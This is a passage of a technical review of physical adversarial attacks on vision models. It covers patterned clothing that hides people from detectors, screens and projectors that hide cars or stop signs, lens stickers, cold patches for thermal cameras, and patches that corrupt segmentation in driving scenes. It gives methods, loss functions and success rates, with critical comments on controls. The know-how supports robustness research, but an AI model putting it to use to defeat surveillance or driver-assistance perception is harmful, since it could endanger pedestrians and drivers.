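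To find out why printed patches do worse than digital ones, Wu and colleagues made "paper dolls". They printed 20 photographs of people, laid small printed patches on top and photographed the result. The patches did only slightly better on the dolls than as full-sized posters, and much worse than in the digital test. Cloth and movement can't explain the loss, because the dolls involved neither. Wu and colleagues mainly blamed the camera's processing, pixelation and compression. But their experiment doesn't rule out the printer, and measurements by Shrestha and colleagues show that printing alone can change colours considerably.

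### Patterns that work wherever the cloth is cut

A single patch on the chest is hidden when the wearer turns around. Covering the shirt with copies of it only partly solves this, because a camera at the side may see the right half of one copy and the left half of the next. *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) introduces AdvTexture, a texture designed so that any large enough piece should work by itself, which lets a tailor cut the cloth anywhere.

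The first step is to train a generator that turns a grid of random numbers into a texture for cloth. The generator consists only of convolutions, which apply the same local calculation at every position, so a larger grid produces a larger texture with the same kind of pattern throughout. This means the generator can be trained on small pieces. Training lowers the detector's confidence scores and the texture's total variation (the differences between neighboring pixels), while another term in the loss keeps different random numbers from all producing the same texture.

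The second stage freezes the generator and searches for one small square of input numbers that works well when repeated. The program treats the square as if its left edge joined its right edge and its top joined its bottom. If the square has four columns, a crop three columns wide that starts at column 3 takes columns 3, 4 and 1. This lets the optimiser improve the pattern across the joins, so the finished square can repeat over any length of cloth.

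Hu and colleagues filmed three people turning slowly in front of a camera 2 metres away and 1.38 metres above the ground, once in a laboratory and once on a brick path. They took 32 frames from each video, or 192 for each garment, and included a texture of random colours as a control.

Two later studies filmed the texture. In one, it hid people from YOLOv2 in 81% of frames over a full turn, 100% of frames at 3 metres and 33% at 4.5 metres. In the other, which used YOLOv5, the success rate in good light was 82% at 3 metres and 21% at 4 metres. Because the studies used different detectors and people, their agreement is good evidence that the texture works from many angles but loses most of its effect a little beyond 3 metres.

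#### Clothes on a simulated body

Other methods model the whole garment on a three-dimensional body. *3D Invisible Cloak* (2020) was an early study that accounted for wrinkles, body curvature and viewing angle. It reports success rates against YOLOv2 of up to 100% for people standing still and 77% for people moving. The AdvCaT method (2023) renders a body in patterned clothes from many directions, pastes the result into background photographs and restricts the pattern to resemble ordinary camouflage.

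Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, used the same rendering method but dropped the camouflage restriction. They also shifted the pattern slightly on the simulated clothes at each step, so that the attack would not depend on the tailor placing it exactly. Two people, between 178 and 188 cm tall, turned in circles in a printed shirt and trousers. The clothes fooled an undefended Faster R-CNN in 96.06% of frames, compared with 47% for Xu's T-shirt. The trousers probably account for some of the difference, since they extend the pattern over much more of the body.

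The camouflage may make the attack less effective. In rendered tests, AdvCaT succeeded in less than 1% of images on each of eight detectors, about the same as or less than plain white or grey patches. In another rendered test, Zhang and colleagues' unrestricted pattern lowered Faster R-CNN's average precision to 0.03%, compared with 88.52% for a random texture. The two tests used different scenes and measures, so they can't be used to calculate precisely how much effectiveness is lost, but together they suggest that the body model alone does not make a pattern effective.

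### When something covers part of the pattern

Hands, bags and folds often hide part of a patch. Ordinary optimisation uses the whole patch at every step, apart from the simulated distortions, so the patch's parts may come to depend on one another. *DePatch* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides the patch into blocks and makes some of them transparent at each step, so that the remaining blocks have to work without them. The grid grows from two by two blocks to six by six. For each grid, the share of transparent blocks rises from 20% to 50%, and the grid shifts randomly so that the patch does not come to depend on fixed block borders. T-SEA's patch cutout is similar but removes a single area.

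In a test that pasted patches into images with simulated noise, rotation and lighting, YOLOv2's average precision was 32.87% with the 2019 patch and 20.06% with DePatch. Masking 10% of the patch raised these figures to 51.47% and 22.35%, and masking 30% raised them to 74.72% and 45.90%. DePatch therefore keeps most of its effect when a small part is masked, but loses much of it when nearly a third is masked.

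Cheng and colleagues then filmed three people with posters fixed to their T-shirts, taking 108 frames for each condition. Their results include success rates for a printed 2019 patch, which the original demonstration video did not provide. That patch succeeded against YOLOv2 in 12% of frames at 1.5 metres, 59% at 3 metres and none at 4.5 metres. DePatch succeeded in 70%, 90% and 83% of frames at the same distances.

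They also made dresses and long- and short-sleeved shirts from a repeating version of the pattern. These are the average success rates on YOLOv2:

| Condition | AdvTexture | DePatch |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 78% | 100% |
| 3 m | 100% | 100% |
| 4.5 m | 33% | 86% |
| One hand in front | 77% | 100% |
| Both hands in front | 55% | 86% |
| Full turn | 81% | 96% |
| Outdoors | 63% | 69% |

DePatch's advantage nearly disappears outdoors. Cheng and colleagues also note that their patterns sometimes make the detector draw a "person" box in the wrong place. They count these frames as successful attacks when calculating the success rate.

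### Photographs and 3D bodies together

*AdvReal* (2025), from a team at Beihang University in China, combines pasted photographs with rendered clothing. At each step, the program pastes the patch onto people in the INRIA photographs and also puts it on a 3D person in a shirt and trousers. It then minimises

$$L = L_{2D} + L_{3D} + 2.5\,L_{tv}$$

The first two terms are the detector's confidence in the photographs and in the rendered scenes, and the third is total variation. The photographs show many different people, and the 3D model adds viewing angles and folds that pasting a flat pattern onto a photograph cannot reproduce. The program makes the folds by finding points where the simulated cloth is under strain and moving them at random, within limits that prevent impossible stretching. It also matches the rendered person's brightness and contrast to those of the street scene behind.

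The team computed a pattern against YOLOv2 and tested it on eight detectors in rendered scenes. It succeeded in 89.39% of images on YOLOv2, 67.32% on YOLOv8, 67.53% on YOLOv11, 70.13% on YOLOv12, 51.08% on Faster R-CNN and 59.09% on the transformer-based Deformable DETR. Two older patterns, T-SEA and AdvTexture, succeeded in only 21.65% and 19.70% of images on YOLOv12. White, grey and noise patches succeeded in no more than about 10% of images on any detector.

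The abstract presents 70.13% as a result from "physical scenarios", but the figure is identical to the result of the rendered test. The filmed trials that compare distances used YOLOv5, and the paper shows example frames for YOLOv12.

For those trials, the team printed six patches on each top and eight on each pair of trousers. They took 111 pictures of each design, about 37 at each distance, so one picture changes the success rate at that distance by nearly three percentage points. The table shows success rates on YOLOv5 for most of the designs.

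| Pattern | Good light: 2 m | 3 m | 4 m | Poor light: 2 m | 3 m | 4 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 patch | 81% | 35% | 27% | 35% | 13% | 11% |
| Xu's T-shirt pattern | 81% | 73% | 8% | 100% | 28% | 14% |
| 2021 naturalistic patch | 65% | 14% | 0% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| AdvTexture | 97% | 82% | 21% | 97% | 83% | 23% |
| T-SEA | 84% | 94% | 81% | 90% | 95% | 98% |
| AdvReal, from YOLOv2 | 81% | 93% | 97% | 94% | 94% | 34% |
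| AdvReal, from YOLOv5 | 84% | 95% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| AdvReal, from Faster R-CNN | 100% | 100% | 92% | 95% | 100% | 100% |

The clothes are effective on YOLOv5, but their advantage over T-SEA is much smaller than in the rendered tests. In good light, the pattern from YOLOv2 averages 90% across the three distances and T-SEA averages 86%. In poor light at 4 metres, the YOLOv2 pattern falls to 34%, while T-SEA reaches 98%. The ranking from the rendered test is therefore wrong for at least some real conditions. The rendered test may also be unreliable, because one table gives T-SEA a success rate of 61.90% on YOLOv2 and another gives 38.10%, apparently with the same settings.

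The results at 2 metres in good light are also suspicious. Every design succeeded at least 65% of the time, including the naturalistic patch, which almost never worked in the other five conditions. Something about the set-up, such as how much of the body fitted in the frame, may have made people harder to detect. Pictures of the same people in plain clothes would settle this, but the paper reports plain patches only in the rendered tests. In poor light, YOLOv5 found people wearing the naturalistic patch in at least 97% of pictures, so darkness alone can't explain the other designs' high success rates.

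In separate videos of people turning through a full circle, *AdvReal* worked best from the front and back and less well from the side, where the camera sees less of the pattern and more of the face, hands and feet.

### What the camera changes

The camera also alters the image before a detector receives it. Most sensors measure only red, green or blue at each pixel, and a processor fills in the missing colours. It then corrects for the colour of the lighting, reduces noise, adjusts brightness, sharpens edges and usually compresses the file. Two phones can therefore record the same shirt with different colours and different amounts of fine detail. Xu's group fitted its colour formula to shirts photographed with one model of iPhone, so the formula combined the effects of ink, cloth and that phone's processing.

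A 2024 experiment by Schack, Petrovic and Saukh, in *Breaking the Illusion*, shows how badly software can predict the effect of lighting. They put a paper patch in one indoor scene with a bottle, a cup, a plant, a tennis racket, a spoon and a picture of a person. The patch was of the type that suppresses detections without covering the objects. They varied one factor at a time and repeated each change digitally:

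- **Size and position:** A larger patch suppressed more detections, and digitally moving it about 400 pixels away from the tennis racket removed its effect on the racket.
- **Rotation:** The patch tolerated about 40 degrees of tilt away from the camera, but turning it by more than 20 degrees within its own plane stopped it from working. The digital and physical results followed a similar trend.
- **Brightness:** The printed patch failed when the picture became so bright that parts of it turned pure white. The digital patch worked at every brightness level. Dimmer light made little difference.
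- **Hue:** Under a coloured lamp, YOLOv3's mAP was 0.4 with the printed patch. When software gave the image a matching tint, it was 0.14, so the digital test greatly overestimated the attack.

The result for hue makes sense physically. Software can shift every colour in an image, but a blue lamp gives red ink very little red light to reflect, so the ink looks dark. Schack and colleagues trained a small network to find the best digital match for the lamp, but the gap remained. The result for brightness is less general because they fixed the camera's exposure to allow overexposure, which a camera with automatic exposure would often avoid. Nobody wore the patch, and the scene never changed, so the exact limits probably don't apply to clothing.

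Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks Against Person Detection*, include the camera in the optimisation. They train a network to imitate a camera's image processing, with adjustable settings, so the program can calculate how a change in the patch will affect the processed image. One part of the program then looks for settings that weaken the patch, while the other changes the patch to withstand them. In simplified form:

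$$\min_{\delta}\,\max_{\theta}\; L_{det}\left(\mathrm{ISP}_{\theta}(x_{\delta})\right)$$

Here *x<sub>δ</sub>* is a scene containing patch δ, ISP<sub>θ</sub> imitates the camera's processing with settings θ, and *L<sub>det</sub>* is high when the detector finds the person. This method concentrates on the worst settings it can find, whereas expectation over transformation would average over random ones.

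Wei and colleagues report that the patch hid people effectively on two cameras and four smartphones. Six devices are a much better test than one phone, but still a small sample of the cameras in use. Designing an attack for the worst case can weaken it in easier ones. When Xu's group computed a pattern against two detectors at once, concentrating on the harder one, Faster R-CNN, raised its success rate against that detector in digital tests from 32% to 47% but lowered it against YOLOv2 from 60% to 53%.

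### Comparing the trials

The table puts some of the filmed results side by side.

| Clothing | Wearers | Detector | Condition | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues' T-shirt | One in each video | YOLOv2 | Walking, all scenes | 57% |
| Wu and colleagues' shirts | One | YOLOv2 | Front and back views | About 50% |
| AdvTexture, filmed by Cheng and colleagues | Three | YOLOv2 | Full turn | 81% |
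| DePatch | Three | YOLOv2 | Full turn | 96% |
| Zhang and colleagues' shirt and trousers | Two | Faster R-CNN | Turning in circles | 96% |
| AdvReal, from YOLOv2 | Not stated | YOLOv5 | 4 m, good light | 97% |
| AdvReal, from YOLOv2 | Not stated | YOLOv5 | 4 m, poor light | 34% |

Success rates seem to have risen a lot since 2019, but the later designs cover much more of the body. The studies also count success differently. Xu's group ignored any box with a confidence below 0.7, while Cheng's, Zhang's and the AdvReal team used a threshold of 0.5. The higher threshold makes an attack easier, so the T-shirt would probably have scored below 57% at 0.5. Wu's requirement that no box remain makes an attack harder. Only comparisons within one study, such as AdvTexture against DePatch, avoid these differences.

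Frame counts can make a trial look larger than it is. Cheng's 108 frames per condition come from three people, and neighbouring frames of the same person are very similar. A shirt that works on only 37% of people would still hide all three of a randomly chosen trio about 5% of the time. Three wearers are therefore enough to show that an attack is possible, but not to estimate how many people it would hide. Likewise, ten videos in one corridor are weak evidence of how an attack would work with a camera on a different ceiling, and most of the measured distances here are under 5 metres.

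Missing controls also make some results hard to interpret. In Cheng's poster test, the T-SEA patch succeeded in 46% of frames at 3 metres and less at the other two distances, but in 75% when the wearer put a hand in front of it. Covering part of a patch should not normally make it more effective. The hand may have made the person harder to detect, or the wearer may have stood at a distance that favoured the attack. The published results don't include a test with a hand in front of a plain shirt, so readers can't tell which explanation is right.

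## Screens, projected light and heat instead of ink

A printed patch has a fixed pattern and only reflects the light that falls on it. A screen gives off its own light and can change its pattern when the camera moves. An attacker with a projector doesn't have to touch the target, but can only add light to the colours already there. Thermal cameras don't record colour, so the attacker has to change how warm the target looks.

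### Screens on a car

For *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models*, Hoory, Shapira and colleagues (2020) fixed one flat screen to the back of a parked car and another to its left side. They filmed the car, cut the video into 471 frames and marked the corners of the screens by hand so that their program could paste each patch in the correct perspective. The program also varied brightness, contrast and noise at random, partly to simulate reflections on the glass.

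They kept the total variation (smoothness) loss but dropped the non-printability score (NPS) because they printed nothing. But a screen also has its own gamut, which they did not measure. The two screens were different models, so the same file may have looked different on each.

The researchers divided the camera's path into ranges of viewing angle and computed separate patches for each. They switched the patches by hand during filming because they had not built a sensor to locate the camera. The camera stayed 4 metres from the car, in an underground car park. The table gives the share of frames in which YOLOv2 detected no car, over a 45-degree range behind the car.

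| Loss | One patch | Two in turn | Three in turn | Four in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectness | 28.45% | 40% | 29.40% | 25.13% |
| Class | 62.39% | 81% | 35.35% | 17.40% |
| Product of the two | 74% | 67.61% | 63.74% | 51.89% |

Switching between two patches improved the attack for two of the three losses, but adding more patches weakened it. Each extra patch leaves fewer training frames for the others, which may explain the decline. The best result in the filmed tests came from a single, unchanging patch computed with the product loss, which succeeded in 90% of frames from the left side, compared with 12% for two patches.

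With the best combinations from both sides, the attack succeeded in 80% of frames over a quarter circle. Some of these frames counted as successes because YOLOv2 labeled the car a bus or a truck. With patches designed to prevent those labels too, the rate was 72%. Outdoors at noon on a sunny day, the original attack succeeded in only 23.2% of frames because sunlight reflected off the screens and washed out the patterns. The patches also transferred poorly to YOLOv3, with a success rate of at most 13.8%.

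Hoory and colleagues did not report a test with blank screens or ordinary pictures, but the objectness patches never succeeded from the left side, so a lit screen alone was not enough to hide the car there. The objectness loss had worked best for hiding people in 2019, but it did much worse than the product loss here.

### Light from a projector

In *SLAP* (2020), Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues used an office projector to cast an adversarial pattern onto a real stop sign. An attacker could switch the pattern on for one approaching car and leave no trace.

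The colour that reaches the camera depends on the surface as well as the projected light. Suppose the room supplies one unit each of red, green and blue light, and the projector can add as much as 6.7 units of each. If the sign's red paint reflects 60% of red light and 5% of blue, full blue projection raises the reflected blue from 0.05 to 0.38, while the red stays at 0.60. White paint that reflects 90% of every colour reflects 6.9 units of blue and only 0.9 of red. The projection therefore turns the white letters blue but leaves the background reddish.

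The colour a camera records depends on both the surface colour and the projected colour, which a list of printable colours can't describe, so Lovisotto and colleagues measured the effect on the sign itself. They projected 27 colours, using three levels each of red, green and blue, and recorded the results with a webcam. They took the median of ten frames to remove camera noise, and left ten frames without projection between colours to let the camera readjust. They then fitted a small neural network, *P*, to predict the recorded colour from the surface and projected colours. Its average error was below 1% per channel, and the measurement took less than two minutes.

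The attack optimises the projected image *w* through this network:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}\left[J\big(f(\text{scene with } \mathcal{P}(x,w))\big)\right] + \lambda \lVert \mathcal{P}(x,w) - x \rVert_p + \mathrm{TV}(w)$$

Here *x* is the plain sign, *f* is the model under attack and *J* is its score for "stop sign". The average covers random backgrounds, distances, angles and brightness levels. The second term limits the visible change, and the third keeps the projection smooth. The projection also uses a grid of only 25 by 25 single-color cells, so that it still works at a distance.

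For the indoor test, the projector stood 2 metres from the sign and cast about 800 lux of white light on it. The camera filmed from up to 12 metres away and up to 30 degrees to either side. The table gives the share of frames in which each network missed the sign. The last two networks are classifiers that receive only a cropped image of the sign.

| Ambient light | YOLOv3 | Mask R-CNN | Gtsrb-CNN | Lisa-CNN |
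|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | 100.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| 180 lux | 99.9% | 91.0% | 85.7% | 100.0% |
| 300 lux | 96.5% | 14.0% | 48.0% | 100.0% |
| 440 lux | 49.5% | 3.3% | 43.7% | 97.4% |
| 600 lux | 17.8% | 0.4% | 7.2% | 57.5% |

The attack on Mask R-CNN had largely stopped working at 300 lux, and the attack on YOLOv3 at 600. Some of the remaining success against the classifiers probably has little to do with the computed pattern. At 440 lux, Gtsrb-CNN missed the sign in 43.7% of frames with the projection made for it and in 40.3% with the one made for YOLOv3. A plain projection of the same brightness would have been a useful control, but the paper does not report one.

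Lovisotto and colleagues also tested the attack outdoors shortly before sunset, at about 120 lux, from a car moving at 10 to 15 km/h with its headlights on. They reused the projections computed indoors. Both classifiers missed the sign in every frame, and both detectors missed it in more than 77% of frames.

They estimate that the attack is practical below about 400 lux, typical of sunrise or sunset on a clear day. They put a sunny day at around 18,000 lux. To keep the same ratio of projected to ambient light as in the 120-lux test, the projector would have to put 120,000 lux on the sign, 150 times as much as in that test. They calculate that even in dim light, a $3,200 projector could provide the necessary 800 lux from at most 7.5 metres away, and a $44,379 one from at most 13 metres.

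### A translucent sticker on the lens

An attacker who can reach the camera could put the pattern on it instead. Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues (2020), in *The Translucent Patch*, designed a sticker that makes a detector miss stop signs but still detect other objects. The sticker affects every frame, however many signs are in view.

A lens can't focus on something stuck to its own surface, so fine detail would be lost. The sticker instead has eight blurred ovals, and the program optimises their positions, sizes, slants and colours. It simulates each recorded pixel as a mixture:

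$$\text{recorded} = (1-\alpha) \times \text{scene} + \alpha \times \text{sticker}$$

With an opacity α of 0.4, a sticker value of 0.2 over a scene value of 0.8 gives 0.56. Opacity fades towards the edge of each oval, and this replaces the smoothness loss. The sticker is still printed, though on transparent paper, so the total loss keeps the non-printability score (NPS), with a weight of 0.01. The other terms lower the stop sign's score, make its bounding box less accurate and penalise changes to the scores of other classes.

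In the physical test, a webcam with the sticker on it filmed driving videos playing on a computer screen. The table shows the share of objects that YOLOv5 missed, out of those it had found through a clean lens.

| Sticker | Stop signs missed | Other objects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised | 42.27% | 21.54% |
| Random ovals | 20.57% | 19.27% |
| Plain red | 93.3% | 82.7% |
| Plain cyan | 98.9% | 81.6% |

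Random ovals had about half the optimised sticker's effect on stop signs. Optimisation added nearly 22 percentage points for stop signs and only 2 for other objects, so it made the attack selective. But a screen can't reproduce the range of brightness in a real street. Zolfi and colleagues also compare the 42.27% with a digital result of 42.47%, which is a fall in average precision and so a different measure. The close match therefore doesn't show that the sticker lost nothing when printed.

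*Adversarial Camera Patch* (2023) describes a similar sticker for an attacker without access to the detector's weights. The search covers position, colour, width and transparency, but the physical version uses only pink, blue and green.

### Cold patches for thermal cameras

A thermal camera measures the infrared radiation that surfaces give off and records one brightness value per pixel. Two inks of different colors can look almost identical to it at the same temperature, so the distance between their RGB values doesn't measure how different they appear. Fine texture is hard to produce because heat spreads through materials and thermal cameras usually have low resolution. Attackers therefore choose the shape, position and temperature of a few larger regions.

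*Thermal Topology Collapse* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier attacks that used light bulbs, heating films in clothing, insulating aerogel, and hot or cold pastes. Bulbs and heating films need a power supply, but insulation only has to keep the wearer's heat from reaching the outer surface. *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (2023) calls the bulbs and an early insulated garment effective but very complex to make.

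Hu and colleagues wanted one arrangement of cold patches that works on many people, where the earlier infrared attacks they list were fitted to particular images or poses. Their design is a grid of six by six blocks, each either present or absent. The edges are curves:

$$B(t) = (1-t)P_0 + tP_1 + 2t(1-t)\,\delta\,n, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

*P*<sub>0</sub> and *P*<sub>1</sub> are fixed neighbouring corners of the grid, and *t* runs along the edge between them. The last term bends the edge in the direction *n*, at right angles to it. The program sets δ for each edge, up to 45% of the grid spacing to either side. The middle of the curve moves by half of δ, so neighbouring edges can't cross and the shapes can be cut from real material.

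The search uses only the detector's confidence scores. It starts with 50 random designs and runs for ten rounds. In each round, it moves every design towards that design's own best version so far and the best design in the group. It tests the designs on many people with random scaling, shifts, noise and cloth-like warping.

When pasted onto test images, the pattern hid 62.42% of pedestrians from YOLOv3, compared with 55.41% for a pattern found by random search using the same kind of blocks. These percentages fit a test set of 157 pedestrians, with 98 hidden in the first case and 87 in the second, so the more elaborate search hid only about 11 more people. Painting the blocks white, as if they were hot, still hid 51.59%. Much of the effect may therefore come from breaking up the body's outline, whatever the blocks' temperature.

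The success rate also depended on the detector attacked. Patterns computed separately for each detector had a success rate of 89.91% on Faster R-CNN but only 20.20% on DETR, a transformer-based detector. The pattern made for YOLOv3 reached 60.20% on Faster R-CNN and 14.30% on DETR.

For the physical test, Hu and colleagues put cold packs at about 24 °C inside a transparent raincoat and took 232 infrared pictures. YOLOv3 missed the wearer every time at 4.8 to 6 metres and in 85.29% of cases at 8.4 metres, and the reported overall rate is 92.59%. The attack worked better physically than in pasted images, which is unusual. The people in the physical test may have been easier to hide than those in the dataset. Hu and colleagues report no pictures of the raincoat without cold packs or with a random layout, so it is unclear how much the computed pattern contributed.

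The surrounding temperature could matter, as ambient light does for a projector. On a winter day, the outside of a coat may be colder than 24 °C, and the packs would then look bright instead of dark.

### One patch for two cameras

Some systems use a visible-light camera and a thermal camera together. To attack both, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) optimised the shape of a patch in *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World*, because both cameras can record an outline but only one records colour. During the search, the program compares the two detectors' scores and adjusts the shape to lower both. The researchers report attack success rates of 73.33% and 69.17%.

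*Two-stage optimized unified adversarial patch for attacking visible-infrared cross-modal detectors* (2023) separately optimises a printed poster for the visible camera and a cold patch for the thermal one, then fixes the cold patch to the back of the poster. This gives the attacker more freedom with colour, but the cold has to pass through the poster before the thermal camera can record it.

### Clothes for event cameras

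An event camera records changes in brightness at each pixel rather than whole frames. A pixel reports an event when its brightness has changed by more than a set proportion, so a motionless person in steady light produces almost no signal. In *Adversarial Attacks on Event-Based Pedestrian Detectors* (2025), Lin, Niu and colleagues set the threshold in their simulation at 0.2 on a logarithmic scale, or a rise in brightness of about 22%. They used black and white blocks because the camera registers colour only as brightness.

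They put the pattern on a 3D body moving according to motion-capture recordings, rendered a video and converted it into events. Every step was differentiable, so the program could follow the gradient from the detector's scores back to the pattern's blocks. There was no smoothness loss, and finer patterns worked better. In the digital test, the detector missed the person in 63.1% of sequences when the blocks were 10 pixels wide on the clothing texture, and in 8.0% when they were 60 pixels wide. The random control reached 4.7%, but its blocks were 60 pixels wide, so it should be compared with the 8.0% result. A random pattern of small blocks might also have done well.

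Patterned legs alone gave 21.9%, compared with 4.7% for the upper body, probably because walking legs produce many events.

The team then printed the pattern on paper and assembled it into clothes. With a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detector missed the wearer in 74.3% of sequences indoors and 46.0% outdoors. Indoors, it missed people wearing two sets of ordinary clothes in 4.3% and 0% of sequences. But the attack's indoor success rate fell to 37.9% at a threshold of 0.1 and to 2.1% at 0.01. An operator who can tolerate more false alarms could therefore weaken the attack by lowering the threshold. The detector was also inaccurate without the attack, with an average precision of at most 19.2% on the ordinary clothes.

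### What carries over from printed patches

All these attacks lower the detector's score for the target, as the 2019 patch did. Expectation over transformation, which averages over random changes, still applies, but the changes have to suit the medium. The table compares the five attacks whose methods are described in the most detail.

| Attack | Variation during optimisation | Colour or temperature | Control of fine detail |
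|---|---|---|---|
| Screens | Brightness, contrast, noise | No restriction | Total variation |
| Projector | Distance, angle, brightness, background | Measured model of the surface | Total variation and a coarse grid |
| Lens sticker | Different road scenes | NPS | Blurred ovals |
| Cold patches | Scale, position, noise, cloth movement | One cold level | Large curved blocks |
| Event-camera clothes | Body movement, camera angle, size | Black and white | Block size |

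NPS still matters only where the attacker prints something in colour. Total variation is useful for screens and projectors, but the other three designs control detail through the shapes themselves. Gradient descent is also optional, since the cold-patch search needs only confidence scores. Such a search suits a design made of a few dozen blocks and curves better than one with thousands of free pixels.

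## Attacks on segmentation networks

A segmentation network classifies every pixel, so the attacker has no single score to lower. An image from Cityscapes, a widely used set of street scenes photographed from a car, is 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, which requires about 2.1 million separate predictions. Each prediction has its own loss, and a change to the patch that causes an error at one pixel can correct an error at another. Changing the labels of pixels under the patch gains the attacker little, because those pixels no longer show the road or the pedestrian. The attacker wants to change labels outside the patch, preferably far from it.

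This is possible because a network also uses a pixel's surroundings to label it. A grey area could be road or wall, but a car on it suggests road. Convolutional networks gather most of this context from neighbouring pixels, layer by layer, although some also pool information from the whole image. Transformers can compare distant parts of an image directly through self-attention.

The usual measure, mIoU, does not show how far from the patch the damage spreads. Suppose some photographs contain 100,000 pixels of road and 10,000 of bus, all labelled correctly until a patch makes the network label 10,000 of the road pixels as bus. The IoU falls to 0.9 for road and 0.5 for bus, so mIoU drops from 1 to 0.7. Only 9% of the pixels have changed label, and all of them may be right next to the patch.

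### A loss for every pixel

Most attacks on segmentation start from cross-entropy, the loss commonly used to train these networks. For each pixel, the loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the correct class. The attacker adds up the losses and changes the patch to raise the total.

In preliminary tests, Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, found that pixels the network already misclassified could outweigh the rest during optimisation. The gradient of a pixel's loss with respect to the network's raw score for the correct class has a size of 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the network assigns to that class. This size is 0.1 for a correctly classified pixel with *p* at 0.9, and 0.99 for a misclassified pixel with *p* at 0.01. The optimiser therefore gets about ten times as strong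 a signal from the misclassified pixel, even though that pixel no longer needs to change.

They split the loss in two and combined the gradients:

$$\nabla L_{adv} = \gamma\,\frac{\nabla L_{right}}{\lVert \nabla L_{right} \rVert} + (1-\gamma)\,\frac{\nabla L_{wrong}}{\lVert \nabla L_{wrong} \rVert}$$

*L<sub>right</sub>* is the summed cross-entropy of the pixels that the network still labels correctly, and *L<sub>wrong</sub>* is the same sum for the pixels it mislabels. Both leave out the pixels under the patch. Dividing each gradient by its length stops the larger one from dominating, so γ alone sets the balance. In the version that worked best overall, γ is the share of pixels outside the patch that are still labelled correctly. As that share falls from 90% to 40%, for example, the weight shifts from mostly flipping new pixels towards pushing the mislabelled ones further from the correct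 answer.

They compared the losses on ICNet, a fast convolutional network, with a patch of 200 by 400 pixels. When the patch moved and changed size at random, the split loss levelled off after about 25 passes through the training images, while ordinary cross-entropy was still improving after 200 passes, or nearly six hours of computing. Every value of γ they tried, from 0.5 to 1, gave a stronger attack than cross-entropy.

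Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, simplify this by averaging the loss over only the pixels that the network still classifies correctly, which is close to setting γ to 1. This removes the need to choose γ, but a pixel stops contributing to the loss as soon as the network misclassifies it, unless it becomes correct again.

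These attacks are untargeted, so any wrong label counts as a success. *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models* (Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues, 2022) also describes a targeted version that makes one class disappear. To remove pedestrians, the program gives each pedestrian pixel the label of the nearest pixel of another class, then optimises the patch to make the network output this altered map. A pedestrian's legs might be labelled as road and the head as building. This would probably be more dangerous than a pedestrian-shaped area of random labels, because the map looks like an ordinary empty street.

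The best loss also depends on what the attacker wants to hide. Shrestha and colleagues used a loss that covers only the vehicle's pixels for their decals on vehicle roofs. When they replaced it with an untargeted loss over the whole frame, the attack success rate fell to zero, because most of the frame was background far from the decal. They did not try the split loss, which might have done better.

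### Patches pasted into street scenes

Nesti and colleagues optimised their patches on 250 Cityscapes photographs and tested them on 500 others. Their mild version of EOT added noise, scaled the patch to between 80% and 120% of its size, and shifted it from the centre of the image by at most half its width and height. It didn't rotate the patch or show it from an angle. For comparison, they also computed patches fixed at the centre with no random changes.

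The table gives mIoU for two patch sizes (in pixels). Without a patch, mIoU was 0.69 for BiSeNet and 0.78 or 0.79 for the other three networks.

| Network | Patch size | Random patch | With EOT | Fixed position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 200 × 400 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| ICNet | 300 × 600 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| BiSeNet | 200 × 400 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| BiSeNet | 300 × 600 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
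| DDRNet | 200 × 400 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| DDRNet | 300 × 600 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| PSPNet | 200 × 400 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| PSPNet | 300 × 600 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

With the larger patch, which covers 8.6% of the image, PSPNet labelled almost nothing correctly. The other three networks, designed for speed, labelled more of the scene correctly. DDRNet was the hardest to attack with EOT, but its score fell from 0.45 to 0.09 when the patch only had to work in one position. Making a patch work despite even small changes in position and size therefore weakens it considerably.

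The random patch lowered ICNet's score by 11 points at the smaller size, apparently because the score includes the pixels under the patch. Rossolini and colleagues excluded those pixels from the score in a later test with the same photographs and patch sizes. ICNet then scored 0.75 with a random patch and 0.55 with an optimised one. Covering part of the scene lowered the score outside the patch by about 3 points, and optimising the patch lowered it by another 20.

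They also divided the same area between two patches, one centred in each half of the image. On ICNet, the optimised pair lowered mIoU to 0.38, 34 points below the result for a random pair. The pair also beat the single patch on DDRNet at every size. This would be expected if each patch mainly disrupts segmentation near it, since two patches have more area around them. On BiSeNet, however, one patch of this size lowered mIoU to 0.32, while two patches sharing the same area lowered it only to 0.45, so the size of each patch seems to matter more than the number for that network.

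#### Printability and smoothness

Nesti and colleagues (2022) write that they added NPS and a smoothness loss so that the patches would work in the real world, but their supplementary material from the same year gives the weights used in the experiments as 1 for the attack, 0.1 for smoothness and 0 for NPS. Because NPS had no weight, none of the published patches, including the printed one, had any restriction on colour.

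The smoothness loss is the squared version of total variation. The program again divides each gradient by its length before applying the weights, because the attack loss grows during optimisation and would otherwise outweigh the other losses. This also avoids the scaling problem with the 2019 weight on total variation.

The supplement states that NPS was not strictly needed for this kind of evaluation and that smoothness was "crucial for transferring to the real world", but gives no measurements for either claim. The first claim is plausible for pasted and simulated patches, which are never printed. The supplement also warns that the brightness and colours of the Cityscapes patches are unrealistic for the surrounding scenes, so the patches would probably be less effective outdoors.

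### A billboard in a simulator

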